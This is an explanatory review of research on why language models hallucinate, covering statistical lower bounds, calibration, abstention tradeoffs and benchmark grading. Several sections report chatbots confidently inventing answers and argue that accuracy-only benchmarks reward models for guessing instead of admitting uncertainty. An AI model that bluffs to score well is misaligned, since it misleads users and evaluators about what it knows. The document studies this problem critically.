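$\mathcal{V}_c$ is the set of valid answers to question $c$, including "I don't know", and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the set of wrong ones. For birthdays, the middle term is 2/364, about half a percentage point. (Without questions, the term is $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$.) The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to answers above that threshold and the share of real answers that fall there.

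A model can fail the test by accepting a wrong date. It does so only if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, so it will produce the date at least that often when asked the question. On the test, the date is one of 364 equally likely wrong answers, and wrong answers make up half of the items, so accepting it adds 1/728 to the test error for that question. Each wrong date the model accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to its error rate when answering as to its error rate on the test.

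The model can also fail by rejecting a valid answer. Suppose 30% of real answers fall below the threshold. They make up 15% of the test items, and the model gets all of them wrong. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also places 30% of its own probability below the threshold. At most 2/364 of probability there can be on valid answers, because each question has at most two of them and each gets at most 1/364. The other 29% or more is on wrong dates, again about twice the test error.

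The theorem's minimum error rate is close to the actual rate for a model that has no information. Suppose every question in the training data about a group of people's birthdays is answered, but the model hasn't seen any of the answers and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just under the threshold, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. By the theorem, at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, of the birthdays it generates must be wrong. The actual figure is 364/365, or 99.7%.

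In Kalai and colleagues' account, errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of text, by whatever method. Their proof does not depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time. People sometimes blame hallucination on word-by-word prediction, because a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date. Kalai and colleagues reply that, statistically, this matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

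### The singleton bound

The reduction implies that the causes of classification errors, which researchers have studied for decades, also cause false answers. For arbitrary facts, the cause is missing information. Kalai and colleagues model such facts by giving each question a single right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data contain $N$ examples, some of which may be abstentions. A question is a singleton if exactly one example gives it a definite answer, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$.

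The full proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, relies on what they call the "key trick". If the training data never answer a question, they carry no information about its answer, so the outcome is the same as if someone drew the answer at random after training. By then the model's choices of which dates to accept or reject are already fixed, so on average it gets half of the test items about unseen answers wrong. The reduction doubles this error, so the resulting error rate is roughly the share of questions whose answers the model hasn't seen, which the singleton rate estimates.

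Let $m$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $M$ the largest. With probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

and there is an efficient method that produces a calibrated model ($\delta = 0$) for which, again with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\leq\; \frac{M}{M+1}\,\text{sr} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

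The second model memorizes every answer in the training data. For a question without a stored answer, it abstains at the rate given by the training distribution for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formulas give these figures:

| Training examples ($N$) | Correction for chance | Error rate is at least | A calibrated model can achieve |
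|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | no bound | 33% |
| 1 million | 12 points | 8% | 21% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19% | 20% |

Here $N$ counts only statements about birthdays. The lower bound is uninformative with 10,000 of them and becomes positive only at about 330,000. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a fair approximation for very large data sets, but the theorem doesn't establish it for small ones.

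The error rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that users' questions follow the same distribution, and they expect higher error rates when they don't. That seems likely if users ask about obscure people, but the rate could be lower if they ask mostly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear repeatedly.

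The theorem assumes that every training example is correct, so cleaning the data doesn't remove the effect. The errors come from information missing from the data. Falsehoods in real training text would, if anything, add more errors.

Adding abstentions to the training data has limited benefit, because it reduces errors by making the model answer fewer questions. Suppose a million examples state birthdays, and 200,000 of these are singletons. A developer adds another million examples that reply "I don't know" to the same questions, in the same proportions. The singleton rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the bound falls with it. But a calibrated model now abstains on half of all questions, including many whose answers it has memorized, and a fifth of its definite answers may still be wrong. A model that only reproduces how often people write "I don't know" will abstain at the wrong times, because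 the phrase reflects what those people hadn't learned, not what the model hasn't.

Almost all country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the lower bound sets no meaningful minimum on their error rate. That doesn't guarantee correct answers, but in practice models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Letter counts, pronouns and invented references

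The reduction also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The right answer, 1, can be worked out from the question alone. Counting the letters is difficult partly because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, the errors came from a limitation of DeepSeek-V3 rather than from the data.

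The error rate is easy to calculate for trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from only the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give the options the same probabilities both times. Averaged over the two sentences, it is wrong at least half the time. More training data would not reduce this error, but basing the prediction on more of the sentence would.

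Formally, let $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ be the lowest error rate on the validity test that any model of a given family could reach. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G}).$$

With two options and $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G}) = 1/2$, this gives the trigram model's error rate of one half. There is no calibration term, so making the model less calibrated wouldn't help. The setting also rules out abstention.

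Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral thesis and got three different wrong titles, each with a wrong year. The singleton argument is harder to apply to invented references, because references are seldom singletons. As Kalai and Vempala note, even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes.

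Both papers therefore suspect that the models are at fault for invented references. A network's parameters have to encode references along with much else, and Kalai and colleagues write in Nature that a network is less reliable than a database of publication titles filled from its own training data. If such a database could prevent the errors, the training data already contained the necessary information. Kalai and Vempala think that developers might even prevent invented references by changing pretraining, without any post-training.

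This is plausible, but it means the theory explains less about the errors that made hallucination famous. Someone with access to the training data could in principle count singletons and predict an error rate before training a model. No comparable method exists for calculating $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ for a large network, so almost any error on a repeated fact can be labeled "poor model" after it happens.

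### Testing the bound on controlled data

Counting the singletons in a commercial model's training data would be very difficult, and the developer would have to share the data first. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead built data sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. PNAS published the work in February 2026, with Kalai and Vempala as reviewers.

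The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. Miao and Kearns took facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They gave each fact a random number of copies, drew 10,000 statements from the pool, trained a model on them and had it generate 10,000 more. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it wasn't among the true facts. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing the distribution of copies, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with it, from about 0% to about 50%.

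The top of that range is consistent with the theorem, even though a singleton rate of 100% seems to imply that nearly everything the model writes is false. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and in these models the two rose together. The singleton rate alone would have overestimated the hallucination rate by a factor of about two. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal between kinds of models and data, and they advise using the bound as a qualitative guide.

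They then fine-tuned four older transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Here too, the models hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower, and they also learned faster.

Miao and Kearns tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making a model less calibrated. In one run with T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained normally for the first two thirds of the run and then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly where it was before the change, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

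In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples at the end of training increased the hallucination rate, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Doing both brought no improvement in any of the four models. Whether miscalibration reduces hallucination therefore depends on which statements gain probability.

The 40% figure also needs care, because it comes from free generation, in which the model effectively picks its own subject. Miao and Kearns think that repetition shifts probability towards facts the model has learned well and away from uncertain ones. If so, the model errs less partly because it returns to familiar material more often, and a user who asks about an unfamiliar person may see no benefit. They also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments support the direction of the theory in small models and on artificial facts, but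 they don't show how much of a modern base model's error rate comes from singletons.

### Is the base model calibrated?

A large enough $\delta$ makes the singleton bound empty, so the argument depends on whether base models really are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect it. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of answers above the threshold. Multiply the probabilities of all of them by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the total is one again. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of $-\log\hat{p}$ that pretraining minimizes, then

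$$\delta = \big|\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})\big| = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}.$$

For example, suppose a model puts 70% of its probability above the threshold, but only 60% of real answers fall there. Then $\delta$ is 0.1, and lowering those probabilities slightly would reduce the loss. Once training reaches a minimum of the loss, no such improvement is left, as long as the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

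The requirement is weak, because a model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it perfectly without having learned anything about the language. In principle, it is also easy to check, because an auditor who can see the model's probabilities can compare the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own texts above it.

The published evidence is less direct. Kalai and Vempala and the 2025 paper both reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration. That kind is intractable to compute for many models because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

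The theorem also implies that if a model can't tell valid answers from invalid ones but makes almost no errors, its calibration error $\delta$ must be large. In Nature, Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

$\delta$ compares what the model writes with what the training text contains. It doesn't measure confidence in the everyday sense, so a large $\delta$ need not mean overconfidence. Suppose the training data answer 90% of questions about birthdays, and an assistant replies "I don't know" to all of them. Its $\delta$ is 0.9 because its replies differ from the training text, but its error rate is zero and it has shown no overconfidence. The 2025 paper uses a separate term, behavioral calibration, for a model that answers when its chance of being right is above a stated target and abstains otherwise. Such a model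 can have a large $\delta$.

On the other hand, a large $\delta$ doesn't guarantee a low error rate. An assistant that answers "1 January" to every question about a birthday, with complete certainty, has a $\delta$ of about 0.997 if the training data always give a date. This miscalibration cancels the lower bound on its error rate, but the assistant is still wrong about 364 people out of 365.

The minimum departure needed to avoid all errors is smaller. A program that only repeats randomly chosen training documents writes nothing new, but it never states a falsehood if the documents are true. With a singleton rate of 20%, about a fifth of new documents will contain something absent from the training documents, which the program cannot produce. Its $\delta$ is therefore about 0.2, just enough to bring the lower bound down to zero.

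The "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title therefore applies only to calibrated models, so they can also deny that hallucination is inevitable. In a December 2025 talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

Getting rid of errors without giving up most correct answers is harder in practice than in principle, though. The model has to depart from the training text selectively, abstaining on the birthdays it hasn't learned and answering the rest. The memorizing program in the upper bound could do this easily because it has a list of every answer it has seen. A neural network keeps no such list, and the theorem doesn't show whether it can work out which answers it has seen. Post-training can also push the model towards confident guesses like "1 January" if guesses earn higher scores than abstentions.

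## What a system gives up if it is never wrong

A program that always abstains makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats true training documents, but neither can do much else. Several theorems describe how much a system must give up to never be wrong. Depending on the theorem, it answers fewer questions, produces a narrower range of output, makes fewer new statements or needs more memory. Some of these losses would affect ordinary users, while others arise only in contrived cases.

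### Unanswered questions

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers systems that reply Yes, No or Abstain to every question. A system is sound if its Yes and No replies are always right, and it covers a set of questions if it replies Yes or No to all of them.

The theorem concerns pairs of sets $A$ and $B$ with no members in common. A third set separates them if it contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. The pair is computably inseparable if no program can decide membership in any separating set. Now suppose a system $F$ replies Yes to every question in $A$ and No to every question in $B$. The questions that get a Yes form a separating set, and $F$ decides membership in it. For an inseparable pair, therefore,

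$$F(x)=\text{Yes on all of } A \;\text{ and }\; F(x)=\text{No on all of } B \;\Longrightarrow\; F \text{ is not computable.}$$

The standard example is a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Let $A$ contain the sentences that the theory proves and $B$ the sentences that it refutes. By Gödel's theorem, there are also sentences that it neither proves nor refutes. No computable system can abstain only on those and correctly assign every other sentence to $A$ or $B$.

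Gödel's method of self-reference shows why. For any system that always responds, it yields a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when the system does not reply Yes to $G$. If the system replies Yes, the theory can prove that it does by checking the computation step by step. This refutes $G$, so the right reply was No. If the system replies No or abstains, the theory can prove that too, which proves $G$, so the right reply was Yes. A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on $G$, even though $G$ has a proof. Adding $G$ to a table of exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because the same method yields a new sentence for the enlarged system.

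Decidable theories don't have this problem. Two examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the elementary algebra of the real numbers. For each, some program correctly answers every question the theory settles. Imamura adds that the existence of such a program doesn't show whether a deployed language model will answer all those questions correctly.

The theorem also requires a system that always responds. An unlimited search for a proof or a refutation would eventually give the right answer for every sentence the theory settles, but a user who had waited a year couldn't tell whether an answer was coming. A time limit guarantees a response, and a longer limit covers more sentences, but no finite limit covers every sentence the theory settles.

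Imamura describes the result as a worst-case theorem, not an estimate of how often real systems hallucinate. The sentence $G$ encodes the system's entire program, so users won't ask about it by accident. Looking things up can increase coverage, but Imamura proves that the same tradeoff returns at every level. A system with an infallible source of answers to the halting problem still faces a harder inseparable pair. Marking guesses is more useful here, because a system that replies "probably provable, but I have no proof" gives the user some information without making a false definite claim.

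### A narrower range

Many requests have several acceptable answers, so a system can be right every time and still never give most of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this with a game. A language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. An adversary secretly picks a target language $K$ from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its members one by one so that every member eventually appears. After each example, an algorithm tries to output a member of $K$ that has not yet appeared, and it is never told whether it succeeded.

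Let $S_t$ be the examples up to step $t$ and $a_t$ the algorithm's output. The algorithm generates from $K$ in the limit if it makes no more errors after some step $t^*$:

$$\exists t^* \;\forall t \geq t^*:\; a_t \in K \setminus S_t.$$

Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always work out which language the adversary picked, even for simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still generate from the language whenever the list of possible languages is countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

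One of their examples shows how much this depends on tolerating early errors. Suppose the target consists of an endless sequence of evenly spaced numbers, such as 100, 107, 114 and so on, plus a finite number of strays. However many examples have appeared, they could all be strays, so no new number is certain to belong, and a system that must never be wrong would have to abstain forever. But a simple rule eventually works: take the two largest numbers so far and continue their spacing, so that 107 and 114 give 121. Every output is right once all the strays have appeared and the two largest examples come from the sequence, although the algorithm cannot detect when this has happened.

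The general algorithm avoids errors by narrowing its output. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that it builds a chain of languages that fit all the examples, each contained in the ones before, and generates from the last one it has reached. The true language $K$ eventually enters the chain permanently. Any language after it in the chain is a subset of $K$, so its strings are all valid. But the algorithm may produce only a small part of $K$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

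They left open whether any method could avoid the sacrifice. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that a large family of language models can't in general produce the full range of valid output without also producing some invalid output.

For example, suppose the target is either all the whole numbers or, for some unknown $m$, the numbers up to $m$ together with all multiples of 10. The examples arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. After 57 arrives, outputting 58 is risky, because $m$ might be 57. A system that is never wrong can output only multiples of 10, and if the target is all the whole numbers, it misses nine tenths of them.

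An algorithm allowed to make some errors can do much better. When the latest example isn't a multiple of 10, it outputs the smallest number that hasn't appeared yet. When the latest example is a multiple of 10, it outputs the smallest multiple of 10 that hasn't appeared yet. If there is a limit $m$, examples that aren't multiples of 10 eventually run out, and the errors stop. If there is no limit, the algorithm produces at least about half of all the whole numbers, regardless of the order of the examples.

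Half is also the best possible guarantee in general, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei have since found an algorithm that achieves this guarantee for every countable list. The impossibility result therefore depends on requiring the system to cover the full range.

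Panigrahi and colleagues ask what changes if errors never stop but stay below some rate. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to $t$ at which the algorithm was wrong, its hallucination rate is at most $\beta$ when

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \leq \beta.$$

For every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate with a hallucination rate of $\beta$ but no lower. Allowing more errors doesn't always let an algorithm cover more of the target language, though. For another collection, an algorithm can generate with finitely many errors while covering a vanishing share of the target, and no amount of hallucination guarantees a larger share.

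These collections are all uncountable. There are only countably many programs, so an uncountable collection must include languages that no program can recognize. It is hard to think of a practical task that would require such a collection. For countable collections, a finite number of errors is enough.

The game also lets the algorithm choose which true thing to say, which chatbots often can't do. If a user asks an assistant to name some rivers, a cautious one can keep to famous rivers, and the user may notice only that its answers are a bit dull. But if the user asks for one person's birthday, a different true statement doesn't help, and the assistant has to answer or abstain.

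The algorithm normally receives only valid examples, so letting it look things up or get corrections changes the problem. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that detecting hallucinations is impossible in general if the detector learns only from correct statements, but becomes possible with expert-labeled errors. Marking guesses is less satisfactory in this setting because the algorithm never learns when its errors have ended. It would have to keep the warning on its output forever, including on infinitely many correct statements.

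### Fewer new statements

The singleton bound of the statistical argument weakens as a model becomes less calibrated, so it leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could generate new statements without error. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that such a model almost certainly can't if the statements are about facts without a pattern. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to statements outside its training data.

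Let $U$ be the set of unseen statements, $H$ the set of false ones and $K$ the largest possible number of facts. The model gives probability $g(U)$ to unseen statements and $g(H)$ to false ones. For any $\delta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$g(H) \;\geq\; g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right).$$

If there are a million unseen statements for every fact and $\delta$ is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. A model that gives 20% of its probability to new statements then hallucinates at least 19.998% of the time.

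At most $K$ of the unseen statements are true, and nothing in the training data makes one more likely than another, so each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. However the model divides its probability among them, the expected share on true statements is therefore at most $K/|U|$.

Das and Srivastava's theorem drops Kalai and Vempala's calibration term and their assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text. Kalai and Vempala needed that assumption to stop their bound from weakening as the training data grew. The theorem still assumes that facts are rare among plausible statements and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

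Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't cover everything people would normally call "innovation". Like Kalai and Vempala's bound, it doesn't apply to new statements that follow from a pattern, such as sums nobody has worked out before.

Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on small n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews, then compared the share of generated sentences that were new with the share that a person or one of four language models judged to be hallucinations. The two rates stayed close. However, the judges decided only whether a text could plausibly be a review, not whether it was true. In a second experiment, with synthetic biographies, the two rates were identical, which Das and Srivastava concede they might have expected.

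People ask about patternless facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people. But an assistant that abstains when it hasn't seen the answer loses very little, because almost all its guesses would have been wrong. If the odds against a guess are a million to one, it gives up about one true statement for every million false ones it avoids. Even for birthdays, a blind guess is right only once in 365 attempts. Labeling it as a guess makes it honest but hardly more useful. Retrieval increases the number of facts the system has seen, but Das and Srivastava note that the system will still hallucinate if it goes beyond them.

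### More memory

The sensible policy for facts that follow no pattern is therefore to answer from the training data and abstain on everything else. A database can do this easily. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows what happens when a system has too little memory to store the facts in full.

A doorman whose guest list has room only for initials will let in every guest, but also any stranger who shares a guest's initials. He could admit fewer strangers by crossing off some guests and writing the other names more fully, but then he would turn away the guests he crossed off.

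Guo and Li consider a system that has seen every fact and must distinguish the facts from a vast number of plausible false claims. Let $\varepsilon_K$ be the share of facts that it rejects and $\varepsilon_N$ the share of false claims that it accepts. If facts are very rare among plausible claims, the minimum memory in bits per fact is

$$(1-\varepsilon_K)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon_K}{\varepsilon_N} \;+\; \varepsilon_K\log_2\frac{\varepsilon_K}{1-\varepsilon_N}.$$

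This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, applied here to the system's verdicts on facts and on false claims. For a system that accepts every fact, the formula reduces to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon_N)$, so each extra bit per fact halves the share of false claims that get through. The formula gives these shares:

| Memory per fact | Accepts every fact | Rejects 10% of facts | Rejects half of the facts |
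|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 in 32 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 20 bits | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 4.4 trillion |

The error rate of 1 in 1,024 applies to each possible answer, and a question about a birthday has 365 of them. If the training data don't include a certain person and the system's errors are independent, there is a 30% chance that it accepts at least one date for that person. With 20 bits per fact, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,900.

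Guo and Li conclude that eliminating false acceptances takes unlimited memory unless the system rejects everything. This is true in the limit, as the number of plausible claims grows without end. For a finite number of claims, a complete list is enough, and it can be small. Listing 10,000 arbitrary 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per number, or 39 kilobytes in total.

So the constraint is how much of its capacity a network uses for such facts, which Guo and Li argue is far less than its parameter count suggests. Learning grammar and reasoning uses the same parameters and reduces the training loss more than storing these facts does. This could help explain why models invent references, which the singleton argument doesn't explain well.

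Suppose a system with little memory gives each claim a probability of being true and is scored by log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. They also prove that the unique best strategy gives every fact the same high probability $x^*$. It gives most false claims zero, but gives the remaining fraction $q^*$ of them $x^*$ as well, so no confidence threshold can separate those false claims from the facts. This strategy needs $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits of memory per fact.

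This affects when developers should introduce abstention. Suppose they take such a system with 10 bits per fact and make it reject half the claims it accepts. The scores don't help them choose which claims to reject, so they have to reject at random. The share of false claims that get through then falls only from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2,048. A system that gives up half the facts from the start can reach 1 in 4.2 million, because it has twice as much memory for each fact it keeps.

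Guo and Li checked the prediction by training tiny transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings did receive the same high scores as the true ones. In a network with one parameter per string, the scores for true and false strings differed by about 12% more than the theoretical minimum for its error level. Increasing the penalty for rejecting facts made the networks accept more falsehoods.

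They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on either 10,000 invented ID numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identification numbers). The results were 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the final tradeoff.

This loss is the most relevant to ordinary use of those discussed so far, because people ask chatbots for phone numbers, publication details and biographical facts. Abstention reduces the errors, but it also withholds some facts the system could have recalled. The ideal system can't mark its guesses because it has no signal for which claims to mark, though a real network that falls short of the ideal might have one. Looking things up works best, because a system that can consult an external database doesn't need to fit the facts into its parameters.

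### Karpowicz's four demands

Michal Karpowicz's theorem, in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, is about the inside of a model. It treats the model as an auction in which components, such as groups of neurons, bid to influence the answer. A perfect auction would have four properties:

- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the others do.
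- Conservation: the payments $p_i$ that the mechanism charges or credits to the components add up to zero, $\sum_i p_i = 0$.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no mechanism can have all four properties when the components "contest" the relevant knowledge, which roughly means that they all share some fact. A truthful and optimal mechanism must set payments by a particular formula from auction theory. When a shared fact links all the components' contributions, these payments can't always add up to zero.

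The conservation axiom is the weakest part of the argument. In a real auction, if payments don't balance, someone outside must supply or absorb money. Karpowicz interprets the imbalance in a model as confidence that the components didn't supply, but a neural network has no such payments. Truthfulness is also an odd requirement. Bidders at an auction have private interests and may gain by lying, whereas training adjusts all of a network's components to reduce the same loss.

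The paper acknowledges several other limits. Its proof never uses the participation axiom. The payments can balance if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, rather than whatever the other components do. The obstruction also disappears if a single answer can express all the relevant truth, as "Canberra" does for a question about Australia's capital.

A second theorem in the paper replaces the payments with prediction losses. Suppose one component gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, another gives it 10%, and the model averages them to 50%. The components' average log loss is 1.20, while the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.69, so averaging lowers the loss by 0.51. Karpowicz calls this imbalance excess confidence, but averaging has added nothing false, and Karpowicz agrees that the imbalance doesn't make an answer wrong.

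It is therefore hard to say which users' questions would be affected, if any. The paper's result about looking things up is more practical. Under certain conditions, a program can check whether an answer follows from a given body of evidence, although the answer may still be false if the evidence is.

Karpowicz illustrates the four demands with a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. Inventing a 15% tariff cut would be a hallucination, and a bare "I don't know" would withhold useful information. A third option is to give the available information about the talks and admit that the outcome is unknown, which is true and leaves out nothing relevant. Karpowicz's only objection is that this reply "may appear irritating and unsatisfying" next to a decisive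 invented answer, because training objectives and human preferences favour complete stories.

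## The incentive argument: accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

None of the limits described so far forces an assistant to invent an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context. Kalai and colleagues compare the chatbots to students who guess on exams because a blank answer can't earn a point.

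Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under binary grading, abstaining never has the best expected score.
2. Most influential benchmarks use binary grading.
3. Developers select and train models by their scores on these benchmarks.
4. Therefore developers end up with models that guess when they are uncertain.

The incentive argument is a proposed explanation for why hallucination survives post-training. It starts from the errors that base models make, including those the singleton bound predicts.

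### Why a guess always beats a blank

Suppose a question has a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader $g$ gives every response either 1 or 0. It gives all abstentions 0 and at least one other response 1. The model doesn't have the answer key, so the best it can do is assign probabilities to the possible graders. Whichever grader is the real one, some response scores 1, and therefore

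$$\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Pr[g(r)=1]\;\geq\;\Pr[\text{some } r \text{ has } g(r)=1]\;=\;1.$$

A sum of zeros can't reach 1, so at least one response has a positive chance of scoring. Its expected score is therefore above zero, which is better than any abstention, because abstentions always score 0.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model with a search engine. Whenever the search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than not answering. Better models don't remove the incentive to guess either, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will remain unanswerable.

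The proof doesn't show that the incentive to guess is large. A blind guess earns an average of 1/4 of a point on a question with four options, but only 1/365 of a point on a question asking for someone's birthday. Even 1/365 favours guessing if a developer looks only at accuracy, but it may not if the developer also cares a little about user complaints.

### Ten benchmarks and one partial exception

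To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two belong to SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The four leaderboards use ten benchmarks in total.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Credit for abstaining |
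|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks from a larger collection | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
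| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Following writing instructions | Checks on each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems from GitHub | The patch passes the tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Multiple choice or match | None |
| WildBench | Real conversations with users | Score from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

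WildBench is the partial exception, but even it probably doesn't reward abstaining. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some faults, which can include hallucinations. "I don't know" would therefore tend to score below a moderately helpful answer that contains a fabrication. This inference rests on the rubric alone, since Kalai and colleagues didn't test how the grader scores abstentions.

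Several of the benchmarks also use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. These judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

Some tests reward abstention. The full HELM suite contains hundreds of evaluations, including a bias test called BBQ. "I don't know" is the correct answer to many BBQ questions, for example when a story doesn't reveal who committed a crime. But these tests get less attention. Kalai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction".

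The review supports the premise about benchmarks fairly well, at least for mid-2025 leaderboards of general ability. The relevance of these benchmarks to hallucination is less clear. Most of them test reasoning, mathematics, programming or instruction following, whereas the statistical theory predicts hallucinations mainly on arbitrary facts. A model could learn to attempt every olympiad problem and still abstain when someone asks for an obscure person's birthday. The argument holds only if a habit of guessing carries over from one kind of question to the other, which is plausible but which the review doesn't test.

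### What 4.6 points of accuracy cost

Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual recall. They asked the questions once as written and once with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would receive credit.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
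| GPT-5-mini, with instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, with instruction to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

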